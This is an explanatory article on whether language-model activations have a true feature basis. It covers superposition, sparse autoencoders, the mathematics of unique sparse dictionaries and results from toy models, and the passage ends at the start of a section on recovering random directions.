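# Do language-model activations have a true feature basis? Sparse dictionaries and dense subspaces

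## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It processes the text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has a few hundred numbers in small models and several thousand in large ones. Later layers can use information such as the language of the passage, or whether a quotation is still open, only if it is encoded in these vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, try to find where in the vectors such information is encoded.

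One influential view is that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large fixed list, and that each direction stands for one meaning. If this is right, the model has a true feature basis, meaning a single set of directions that is complete, unique and used by the model itself. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, whichever method a researcher uses to look for it. In mathematics a basis has exactly as many members as the space has dimensions, but interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, and their list may be many times longer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and took no side.

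### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector of each token separately. Both read from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

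h_ℓ = h₀ + (the sum of all attention and MLP outputs up to layer ℓ),

where h₀ is the vector with which the token enters the first layer. Most of the work on feature bases takes its activation vectors from this stream.

A vector of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space, also written as d numbers. The readout along a direction measures how far an activation vector points along it. We compute it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

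The obvious directions to try first are the vector's individual entries. Inside an MLP, where researchers call these entries neurons, there is some reason to treat them as special, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such privileged entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for representations of this kind, one could apply an invertible linear map to the vector and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but every entry would mean something different.

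Even where neurons are special, many respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are the main reason researchers turned from single entries to directions in general. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions, and that the readout roughly measures how strongly each concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this claim about some concepts from a strong version about all of them.

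Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose directions from data. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of vector entries. The vision scientists Olshausen and Field pointed out in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that this suits data that form a Gaussian cloud, a smooth blob that may be longer in some directions than in others, but misses other kinds of structure. PCA also returns at most d directions in d dimensions.

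### Three features in two dimensions

A model may need to represent far more properties than it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. In a d-dimensional space, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also shows up faintly in the readouts of its neighbours.

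The smallest useful case fits on a sheet of paper, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it in their survey of the subject. Take three directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of these vectors has a readout of 1 along itself and −0.5 along either of the others. Suppose that feature 1 is active with strength 1 and the others are off. The activation vector is then w₁, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it to the readouts gives 1, 0 and 0, so the correct strengths of all three features are recovered from a two-dimensional vector.

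Next, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1. The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the −1, but both active features appear at half their true strength. A better decoder could still recover the true strengths if at most two features are active and strengths cannot be negative, because each point in the plane is then a combination of the directions in only one way. If all three features are active at equal strength, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this from the case where no feature is active.

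Interference matters more when features are active together more often. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 3 tokens in 10,000, or 1 per cent of the tokens where any feature is active. If each feature is instead active on half of all tokens, two or more are active together on half of all tokens, and the readouts are wrong on most of the tokens where any feature is active. Superposition therefore causes few errors only when features are rarely active, which is what people mean when they say it needs sparsity.

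PCA cannot find the three directions. If the features vary equally and independently, the variance in the plane is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any pair of axes. When the features are sparse, however, most of the nonzero points lie along three spokes that are easy to see in a plot. A method that looks for spokes could therefore find the three directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

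A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method of that kind. It is a small network, separate from the language model, which researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes one number for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

The decoder adds up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its number:

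ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec.

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions. A latent is a dictionary entry together with its activation value and decoder direction. The readouts in the plane, followed by a ReLU, were a small encoder with three latents.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

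The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Barez and colleagues explain that the decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the activations any sparser.

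Two numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and unexplained variance is the share of variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction misses.

The three common variants differ in how they switch latents off:

- ReLU SAEs rely on the L1 penalty, which has the side effect of making active latents too weak.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero.
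- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and pass a value on unchanged only if it exceeds the threshold.

The dictionaries are large. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a widely used set for GPT-2 small that has 24,576 latents per layer, about 32 times the width of the model's residual stream. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, uses JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma models and TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama. These SAEs have ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents, of which hundreds are active at a time.

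A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is part of the language model, and whether the two match is an empirical question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) distinguished the two more carefully, using one symbol for the network's unknown features and another for the entries of the learned dictionary. Their stated goal was for every feature to have a dictionary entry close to it.

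### Where the idea came from

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a system of 192 basis functions on small patches of photographs of natural scenes, minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. The learned functions were localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. On artificial images built from known sparse parts, the method recovered the parts, even when they were not perpendicular. A year later, Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) concentrated on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, here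 of 300 numbers. The vector for "tie" was close to a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the electrical wire). About 2,000 shared "atoms", with at most five per word, were enough to pick out many such senses.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, demonstrated it in small artificial networks, and suggested dictionary learning as one way to undo it. SAEs for language models followed in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, building on earlier work by Lee Sharkey and others, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones. The group conjectured that an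 "idealized set of features" underlies all the dictionaries, and that dictionary learning would return this set if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. They also called these the "true features", in quotation marks.

### Seven claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a model has a true feature basis combines several smaller claims. Some of these could be true and others false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The researcher Lewis Smith has called a closely related position the "strong feature hypothesis".

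| Claim | What would make it false | Does a true feature basis require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Features are linear | The model represents some properties in a form that no sum of directions captures | Yes |
| There are more features than dimensions | The features fit along perpendicular directions | No |
| Few features are active at once | Many features contribute to every token | No, though SAEs depend on it |
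| Each feature is one-dimensional | Some features fill a plane or run along a curve | Yes |
| The list is complete | Activation vectors contain features that the list lacks | Yes |
| The list is unique | A different list describes the same activations equally well | Yes |
| The model computes with the list | Later layers respond to other combinations | Yes |

We learn very little from linearity alone, because any d independent directions, even random ones, can reconstruct every vector in a d-dimensional space exactly if all of them may be active. The claim has content only if the directions also mean something or if a few of them suffice. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) therefore state linearity and sparsity as two separate hypotheses in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. A true feature basis requires the strong version of linear representation, but finding a direction for one concept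 supports only the weak version.

Polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, in which two features lie on perpendicular axes that are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and each has its own dimension. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing in the example is in superposition. These examples weaken one argument for long feature lists, but they don't settle whether a true feature basis exists,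 since a short list could be just as real.

Features must be one-dimensional for a list of their directions to be unique. If a feature fills a plane, any two independent directions in the plane describe it, so the choice of which two to list is arbitrary. A list of subspaces, some of them lines and others larger, could still be unique, but SAEs are designed to find single directions.

Completeness depends on what an SAE's reconstruction leaves out. The reconstruction is never perfect, and researchers who insert an SAE into a running model usually add the missing part back as an error term so that the output does not change. The list of features may be complete if the missing part is noise, but not if it contains features.

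Uniqueness can fail at two levels. First, there may be more than one way to write a vector in a given dictionary. In the plane above, for example, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. Second, the dictionary itself may be one of many. Arora and colleagues observed that the vector for "tie" alone can be split into senses in infinitely many ways, and that the need to reuse the same atoms for thousands of other words narrows the choice. A dictionary is identifiable when the data permit only one, apart from the order, sign and scale of its directions.

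A dictionary could be identifiable yet describe only the statistics of the activations and play no part in the computation. Shi and colleagues therefore separate six levels of claim, from "some decoder can read this property from the activations" up to "an account in terms of features predicts what the model will do in cases it was not fitted to". Identifying a direction is the third level. Showing that the model uses it takes an intervention, such as removing the direction (ablation) and seeing how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues likewise feared that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access, and they preferred the SAE partly because its encoder resembles an MLP layer.

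The requirements do not include sparsity, so a feature basis could contain both sparse and dense features. If we add a third dimension perpendicular to the plane and place along it a feature that varies on every token, the new feature and the other three do not interfere with one another's readouts. The space then has a dense subspace, a set of dimensions in which activations vary on most tokens, alongside a sparse part in superposition. A feature that is active most of the time would interfere constantly with any feature whose direction it overlapped, which favours giving it its own dimension. When Elhage and colleagues made all five features of a two-dimensional toy network dense, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. Arora and colleagues may have found a similar mix of dense and sparse parts in word vectors. They discarded around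 100 of their 2,000 atoms as meaningless because many words used them or no word lay near them, and suspected that grammar and very common words were responsible.

A dense subspace would therefore refute the claim that activation vectors are entirely sparse, but not the claim that they have a sparse part with its own directions. However, if the activations inside a dense subspace of several dimensions form a round Gaussian cloud, every rotated set of axes describes them equally well, so the activations alone give no reason to call any one set the true basis for that subspace.

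## What mathematics says about when a sparse feature set is unique

The mathematics of sparse coding, most of it older than today's language models, covers three questions that are easy to confuse: how many features fit into a space of d dimensions, whether a decoder that already knows the directions can recover the strengths of the active features, and whether activation vectors alone determine the directions. An SAE has to find the directions itself, so results about capacity or about decoding with known directions can't show that it will succeed.

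### Storing features and reading them back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature has a fixed probe direction whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within a tolerance ε.

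Suppose that a model has m features, that at most k of them are active at once, and that every strength lies between −1 and 1. How many dimensions the model needs depends on the decoder:

- With sparse optimisation, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every strength exactly. The decoder looks at all the combinations of strengths that reproduce the vector and takes the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.
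- With one linear probe per feature, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to recover every strength to within ε, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These are the bounds that Garg and colleagues proved.

Both guarantees cover every combination of k active features, and both leave out constant factors. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, doubling k roughly doubles the width that sparse optimisation needs and roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need. The lower bound also assumes that ε is larger than √5 · k^1.5/√m. This threshold is about 0.07 for 10 active features out of a million. For 40 out of 100,000, which is closer to a real SAE, the threshold is about 1.8. Since no strength exceeds 1, the bound does not constrain that case.

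The k² arises because interference adds up. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features together disturb a readout by less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is on the order of (k/ε)² log m.

A probe can point in a different direction from the one that represents its feature. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction overlap, but both probes still work perfectly if each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. "The direction" of a feature is therefore ambiguous, and there may be good reason for an SAE's encoder and decoder to use different directions for the same latent. Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to each probe barely increases the number of features, so a standard SAE encoder faces much the same limit.

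The requirement is weaker if the decoder may occasionally fail. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, assumes random feature directions and asks only that the readouts be accurate with high probability for a given set of active features. On the order of k log m dimensions are then enough even for linear probes. Without noise, the condition is

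d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p),

where p is the permitted probability of failure. For 40 active features out of 100,000, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, this gives about 5,400 dimensions, which is comparable to the width of a large language model. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, found a similar gap for on-off features that a ReLU readout has to detect. If the directions are well spread, the readout almost always detects the right features as long as their number is well below d/log m, but the guarantee for every combination stops at around √d.

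Large-scale superposition is therefore mathematically possible, and a simple readout can usually cope with it. All of these results take the directions as given.

### When a known dictionary gives only one code

A code is the list of strengths that describes a vector in terms of a dictionary. Even if the dictionary is known, a vector may have several codes that are equally sparse. The simplest test for this uses mutual coherence, μ, which is the largest overlap (ignoring sign) between any two directions of length one in the dictionary. It is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide or are opposite. A code with k active entries is the only one that sparse if

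k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo proved this for dictionaries made of two perpendicular bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen extended it to every dictionary.

For the three directions at 120 degrees in the previous section, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the test guarantees uniqueness only when a single feature is active. If strengths can be negative, uniqueness does fail with two active features, because w₁ + w₂ is the same vector as −w₃. Two active features caused no ambiguity earlier only because strengths could not be negative.

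Donoho and Elad derived the coherence test from a more general one based on the spark, the smallest number of dictionary directions that can cancel each other out. If two different codes for the same vector each have k active entries, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. If k is less than half the spark, no such combination exists and the code is unique. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, proved that small noise causes only small errors whenever k is less than half the spark. Earlier proofs covered only the much smaller range of k that coherence allows.

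The coherence test is too strict for realistic SAEs. By the Welch–Rankin bound, m directions in d dimensions always have a coherence of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.033, so the test guarantees uniqueness only up to 15 active latents, even for the best possible dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with 40 active latents. Real dictionaries are also far from the best possible. ReLU and TopK SAEs allow only positive strengths and often learn both a direction and its near-opposite, which pushes the coherence close to 1.

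Good reconstruction does not remove the ambiguity. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) discusses an extreme case where the spark is 2, so no code is guaranteed to be unique, yet all the possible codes rebuild the same signal.

A less pessimistic condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires that every code z with at most k active entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

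where D is the dictionary, Dz is the vector that the code rebuilds, ‖·‖ is length, and δ is a small number. In other words, any k directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Suppose that this holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, and that two codes with k entries rebuild the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k entries and rebuilds zero, so its own length must be zero and the codes are identical. Vompa cites a stricter classical condition, δ below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) for 2k entries, under which sparse optimisation finds the code efficiently and tolerates noise.

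Suitable random dictionaries satisfy the property, as Shi and colleagues note, but a learned dictionary is not random and may not satisfy it. Nobody can check this directly, because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096. Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, since their features are correlated. To get around this, they describe fine-tuning the language model together with the SAE while pushing the dictionary directions to be closer to perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are features of the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

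The worst case may be rare. *The Sparsity Gap* proves that, for suitable dictionaries, a vector built from randomly chosen entries is unlikely to have a second, equally sparse code, even when k is nearly proportional to the number of dimensions. But features in text do not occur in random combinations, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data can determine both uniquely. They assume that every data vector is an exact combination of at most k out of m directions, that no two such combinations give the same vector, and that the data include enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of m directions that describes all the data with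 at most k active entries per vector is the same apart from order and scale, whichever algorithm found it.

Such proofs are geometric. All the vectors with the same k active features lie in one k-dimensional subspace, which can be identified from enough examples. If two of these subspaces have only one feature in common, they intersect in a line along that feature's direction. The directions can therefore be recovered because features occur in different combinations, and two features that always occurred together could not be separated.

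When the active features and their strengths are random, k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k features are enough for the theorem to hold. This is about 650,000 vectors for 100 features with 3 active, but about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with 40 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data and gives partial guarantees when the learned dictionary has more entries than the true one.

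These theorems all assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data, so we can't use them to establish whether this is true of a language model's activations. If it is only roughly true, the SAE's reconstruction error may be large enough that several different dictionaries fit the activations.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, adapted the theory to SAEs whose size need not match the number of true features. Under their conditions, any other valid dictionary either matches the true one approximately or splits its features into finer pieces, so the smallest valid dictionary is essentially unique. The main conditions are:

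- only a small, fixed number of features are active in each vector;
- a feature is reasonably strong on average when it is active;
- different features have nearly perpendicular directions;
- among the vectors that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is well below 1/√m.

The condition on co-occurrence rules out dense features. With m = 100,000 features, the limit of 1/√m is about 0.3 per cent. A feature that is active on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, is also active on 10 per cent of the tokens that contain any given other feature, which is about 30 times too often. Language-model activations that include dense features therefore do not satisfy the conditions as a whole, though part of them may.

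Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified method of training SAEs finds all the features. The method sets the offset of each latent so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. The proof also assumes, among other things, that feature directions are random, that features occur with similar frequency, and that the dictionary is large enough. The required size can grow exponentially with the number of active features. In simulations, much smaller dictionaries were enough, but the co-occurrence threshold mattered. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent.

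Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more negative conclusion. They analysed an SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and found that it generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Even an ideal decoder could not recover the original strengths, because 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector.

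The SAE in this example has the correct directions but gets the features' strengths wrong. According to Cui and colleagues' analysis, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error for this kind of geometry, so their result is mainly about recovering the strengths. They also prove that the true directions are the only solution when the SAE has exactly the right number of latents, no two features overlap positively, and the share of tokens on which each feature is active approaches zero. The proof does not cover ordinary levels of sparsity.

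The training objective may also have a clear optimum that differs from the model's own set of features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the standard loss with an L1 penalty. One result favors SAEs, since two independent sparse features are stable whatever the angle between them. But in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. If a model had one feature for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) and another for digits within base64 text, an optimal dictionary could not contain both and would have to divide the text into different categories. The optimum also depends on the size of the dictionary, so the loss alone does not define one natural list of features for all sizes. As the dictionary grows, its categories become finer until every distinct direction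 in the data has its own latent.

### One dictionary with two codes

Researchers usually test whether an SAE is reproducible by retraining it from another seed and comparing the dictionaries, which often differ. Nelson and colleagues argue that even identical dictionaries would not establish reproducibility, because the two SAEs might still activate different latents on the same input. They prove that there is a dictionary for which any SAE can be matched by another with exactly the same directions and reconstructions but different active latents on some inputs.

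A version of their construction fits in a plane. Let the dictionary contain four directions of length one:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
- d₃ = (0.89, 0.45)
- d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also about 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Both codes have two active latents, with none in common. An L1 penalty would favour the second code because its strengths add up to about 1.5 rather than 2, but the objective of a TopK SAE that keeps two latents doesn't distinguish between them. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training usually produces them. In the general construction, all the directions lie in a subspace of only k dimensions, which would be an odd result for an SAE trained on varied text.

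To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. Their version requires only that the latents active on any two tokens in the data, taken together, be nearly perpendicular to one another. They then prove that two SAEs trained on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign, if both satisfy this condition and a few others. The reconstruction error must be small on every input, each latent must sometimes be the only one that two tokens share, and the activation strengths must vary enough. As the reconstruction error goes to zero, so does the difference between the SAEs. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that the original condition on the variety of strengths was too weak, and the current version has a stronger one.

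The theorem explains what makes codes reproducible, but it does not guarantee uniqueness for any real SAE. The error the proof allows shrinks as the number of possible sets of k latents grows. With 40 active latents out of 4,096, it is far smaller than the error of any trained SAE. If even one dense latent were active on every token, the theorem would not apply to the dictionary at all, because any two tokens would share that latent and no other latent could be the only one they had in common.

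Nelson and colleagues also modified the TopK SAE in three ways. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition, and, in one variant, replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They trained each version several times on artificial data with 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the table, code overlap is the share of active latents that two runs have in common after the directions in their dictionaries are paired. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity of the paired directions.

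| Version | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly reproducible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary TopK SAE, because the artificial strengths could be negative and it needs two latents per direction to represent that. On Pythia, most of the gain comes from allowing negative strengths. Adding the isometry penalty reduces the overlap, and the five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction but the least reproducible codes. The penalty did help when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder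 with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, and it raised the overlap for a vision model. They suspect that the remaining gap is mostly due to difficulties in training, but say the SAEs may also be too small. It is also possible that the activations lack the structure the theory assumes.

Agreement between runs is only a minimum requirement, because two runs could agree by sharing the same bias. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to have recovered the true source of the data.

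### Why sparse directions are visible and Gaussian ones are not

Two features in a plane are enough to see why these theorems need sparsity. Suppose that the strengths x and y vary on every token, independently of each other, and that each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density at a point is proportional to

exp(−(x² + y²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the new strengths are x cos θ + y sin θ and y cos θ − x sin θ. Each is again Gaussian, with variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The rotated strengths therefore have the same statistics as the original ones, and we cannot tell from any amount of data which pair the model started with.

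If each feature is active on only 10 per cent of tokens, again independently, both are off on 81 per cent of tokens. Exactly one is active on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent, and these points lie on the two axes. Both are active on the remaining 1 per cent, which are the only points off the axes. So 18 out of 19 nonzero points lie along one of the two feature directions. Axes at 45 degrees to these could still describe every point exactly, but nearly all the nonzero points would need two active entries instead of one, and L0 would rise from 0.2 to 0.38. Sparsity is therefore a reason to choose the original axes.

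The directions are hidden because the strengths are Gaussian, not because they are dense. If two features have independent strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1, both are active on practically every token, but their combined activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature directions. A dense subspace may therefore have directions that are recoverable in principle, although an SAE may not be the right tool to find them because it relies on sparsity.

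If a dense part of the activations is close to Gaussian, researchers can hope to find its subspace but not the individual directions inside it. The subspace may stand out because it has high variance, or because activation vectors lie close to it whenever the sparse features are weak. Suppose the subspace is a plane, and two SAEs each learn a perpendicular pair of directions in it, with one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. The best match between their latents has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, even though both SAEs have found the same plane. For such latents, it makes more sense to compare subspaces. Theorists have also shown that subspaces can be recovered for some features that lie on curves. Evidence from outside the activations, such as how later layers read from the plane, might still favour one pair of axes.

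PCA returns a single set of axes for a Gaussian cloud if no two components have equal variance. But it requires those axes to be perpendicular, and we have no reason to expect a model's features to be. Suppose two features have independent strengths, each with variance 1, and lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The variance is greatest halfway between them, at 1.6 along (0.89, 0.45), and smallest in the perpendicular direction, at 0.4 along (0.45, −0.89). PCA returns these two axes, and neither lies along a feature. It returns the same axes even if the features are sparse.

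## Tests on data and models with known features

The uniqueness theorems assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data. Nobody can check this assumption for a language model, but researchers can generate data from a dictionary they chose and test whether a network stores the dictionary's directions or an SAE finds them. They can also train a transformer on a board game, where they know the position of every piece at every move.

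### Toy models of superposition

In 2022 it was unclear whether any trained network would store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a very small network. Its input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

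h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so we can read from the weights which features the network stores and how much they overlap. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance, because some features are more useful to a real model than others.

Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It represents only the m most important features, one per dimension, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stores four features as two opposite pairs when each feature is absent from 80 per cent of samples. When each is absent from 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon.

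Opposite pairs work because the ReLU removes the negative readout of the inactive feature, as it did for the three directions at 120 degrees. A pair fails only when both features are active and partly cancel. Shi and colleagues show that as the two features become sparser, the share of their variance that a ReLU decoder misses goes to zero, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

Whether a network represents a feature depends partly on the feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance and sparsity of the second feature. That feature was either not represented, given the whole dimension or stored in superposition, with sharp transitions between the three outcomes. In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate groups with regular shapes, such as triangles,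 tetrahedra and pentagons.

The experiments with correlated features are more relevant to dense subspaces. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network three pairs of features. The two features in a pair were always active together, but at unrelated strengths. When each pair was active on 5 per cent of samples or fewer, the network stored all six features, with the two in each pair side by side. When pairs were active on more than about a quarter of samples, it stored only one direction per pair, the pair's first principal component, which lies halfway between the two features. At still higher rates, the solution was equivalent to PCA. So even if the data contain separate features, a network may store only a blend of them, and no method could then recover the originals from its activations.

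Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, strengthened the basic result by repeating the experiments with three seeds per setting. With 40, 80 or 160 features in 20 dimensions, no feature had its own dimension once sparsity, the share of samples from which a feature is absent, reached 80 per cent. With 20 features in 20 dimensions there is no reason for superposition, yet about 82 per cent of features appeared to be superposed at 99 per cent sparsity. The apparent superposition disappeared with longer training, because very sparse features appear in few batches and the network learns them slowly.

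In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved that superposition is optimal in a close variant of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power tᵐ. If features are active with a very small probability p, the best arrangement without overlap lowers the loss by order pd in d dimensions, while superposition lowers it by order pdᵐ. For a cubic function and 10 dimensions, the reduction from superposition is about 100 times as large, ignoring constant factors. The result requires more than dᵐ features, and the bounds are tight only when p is below about 1/dᵐ, or 1 in 1,000 in this example.

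These results prove that superposition can arise from ordinary training and can be the best solution, but not that it dominates in language models. The toy network only has to copy its input, and the experimenters chose a level of sparsity that favours superposition. The amount of superposition also depends on training settings. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as a good tool for changing it. Superposition doesn't guarantee that every feature is present either. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which some features overlap while the network leaves out others. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

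### Recovering 3,200 random directions

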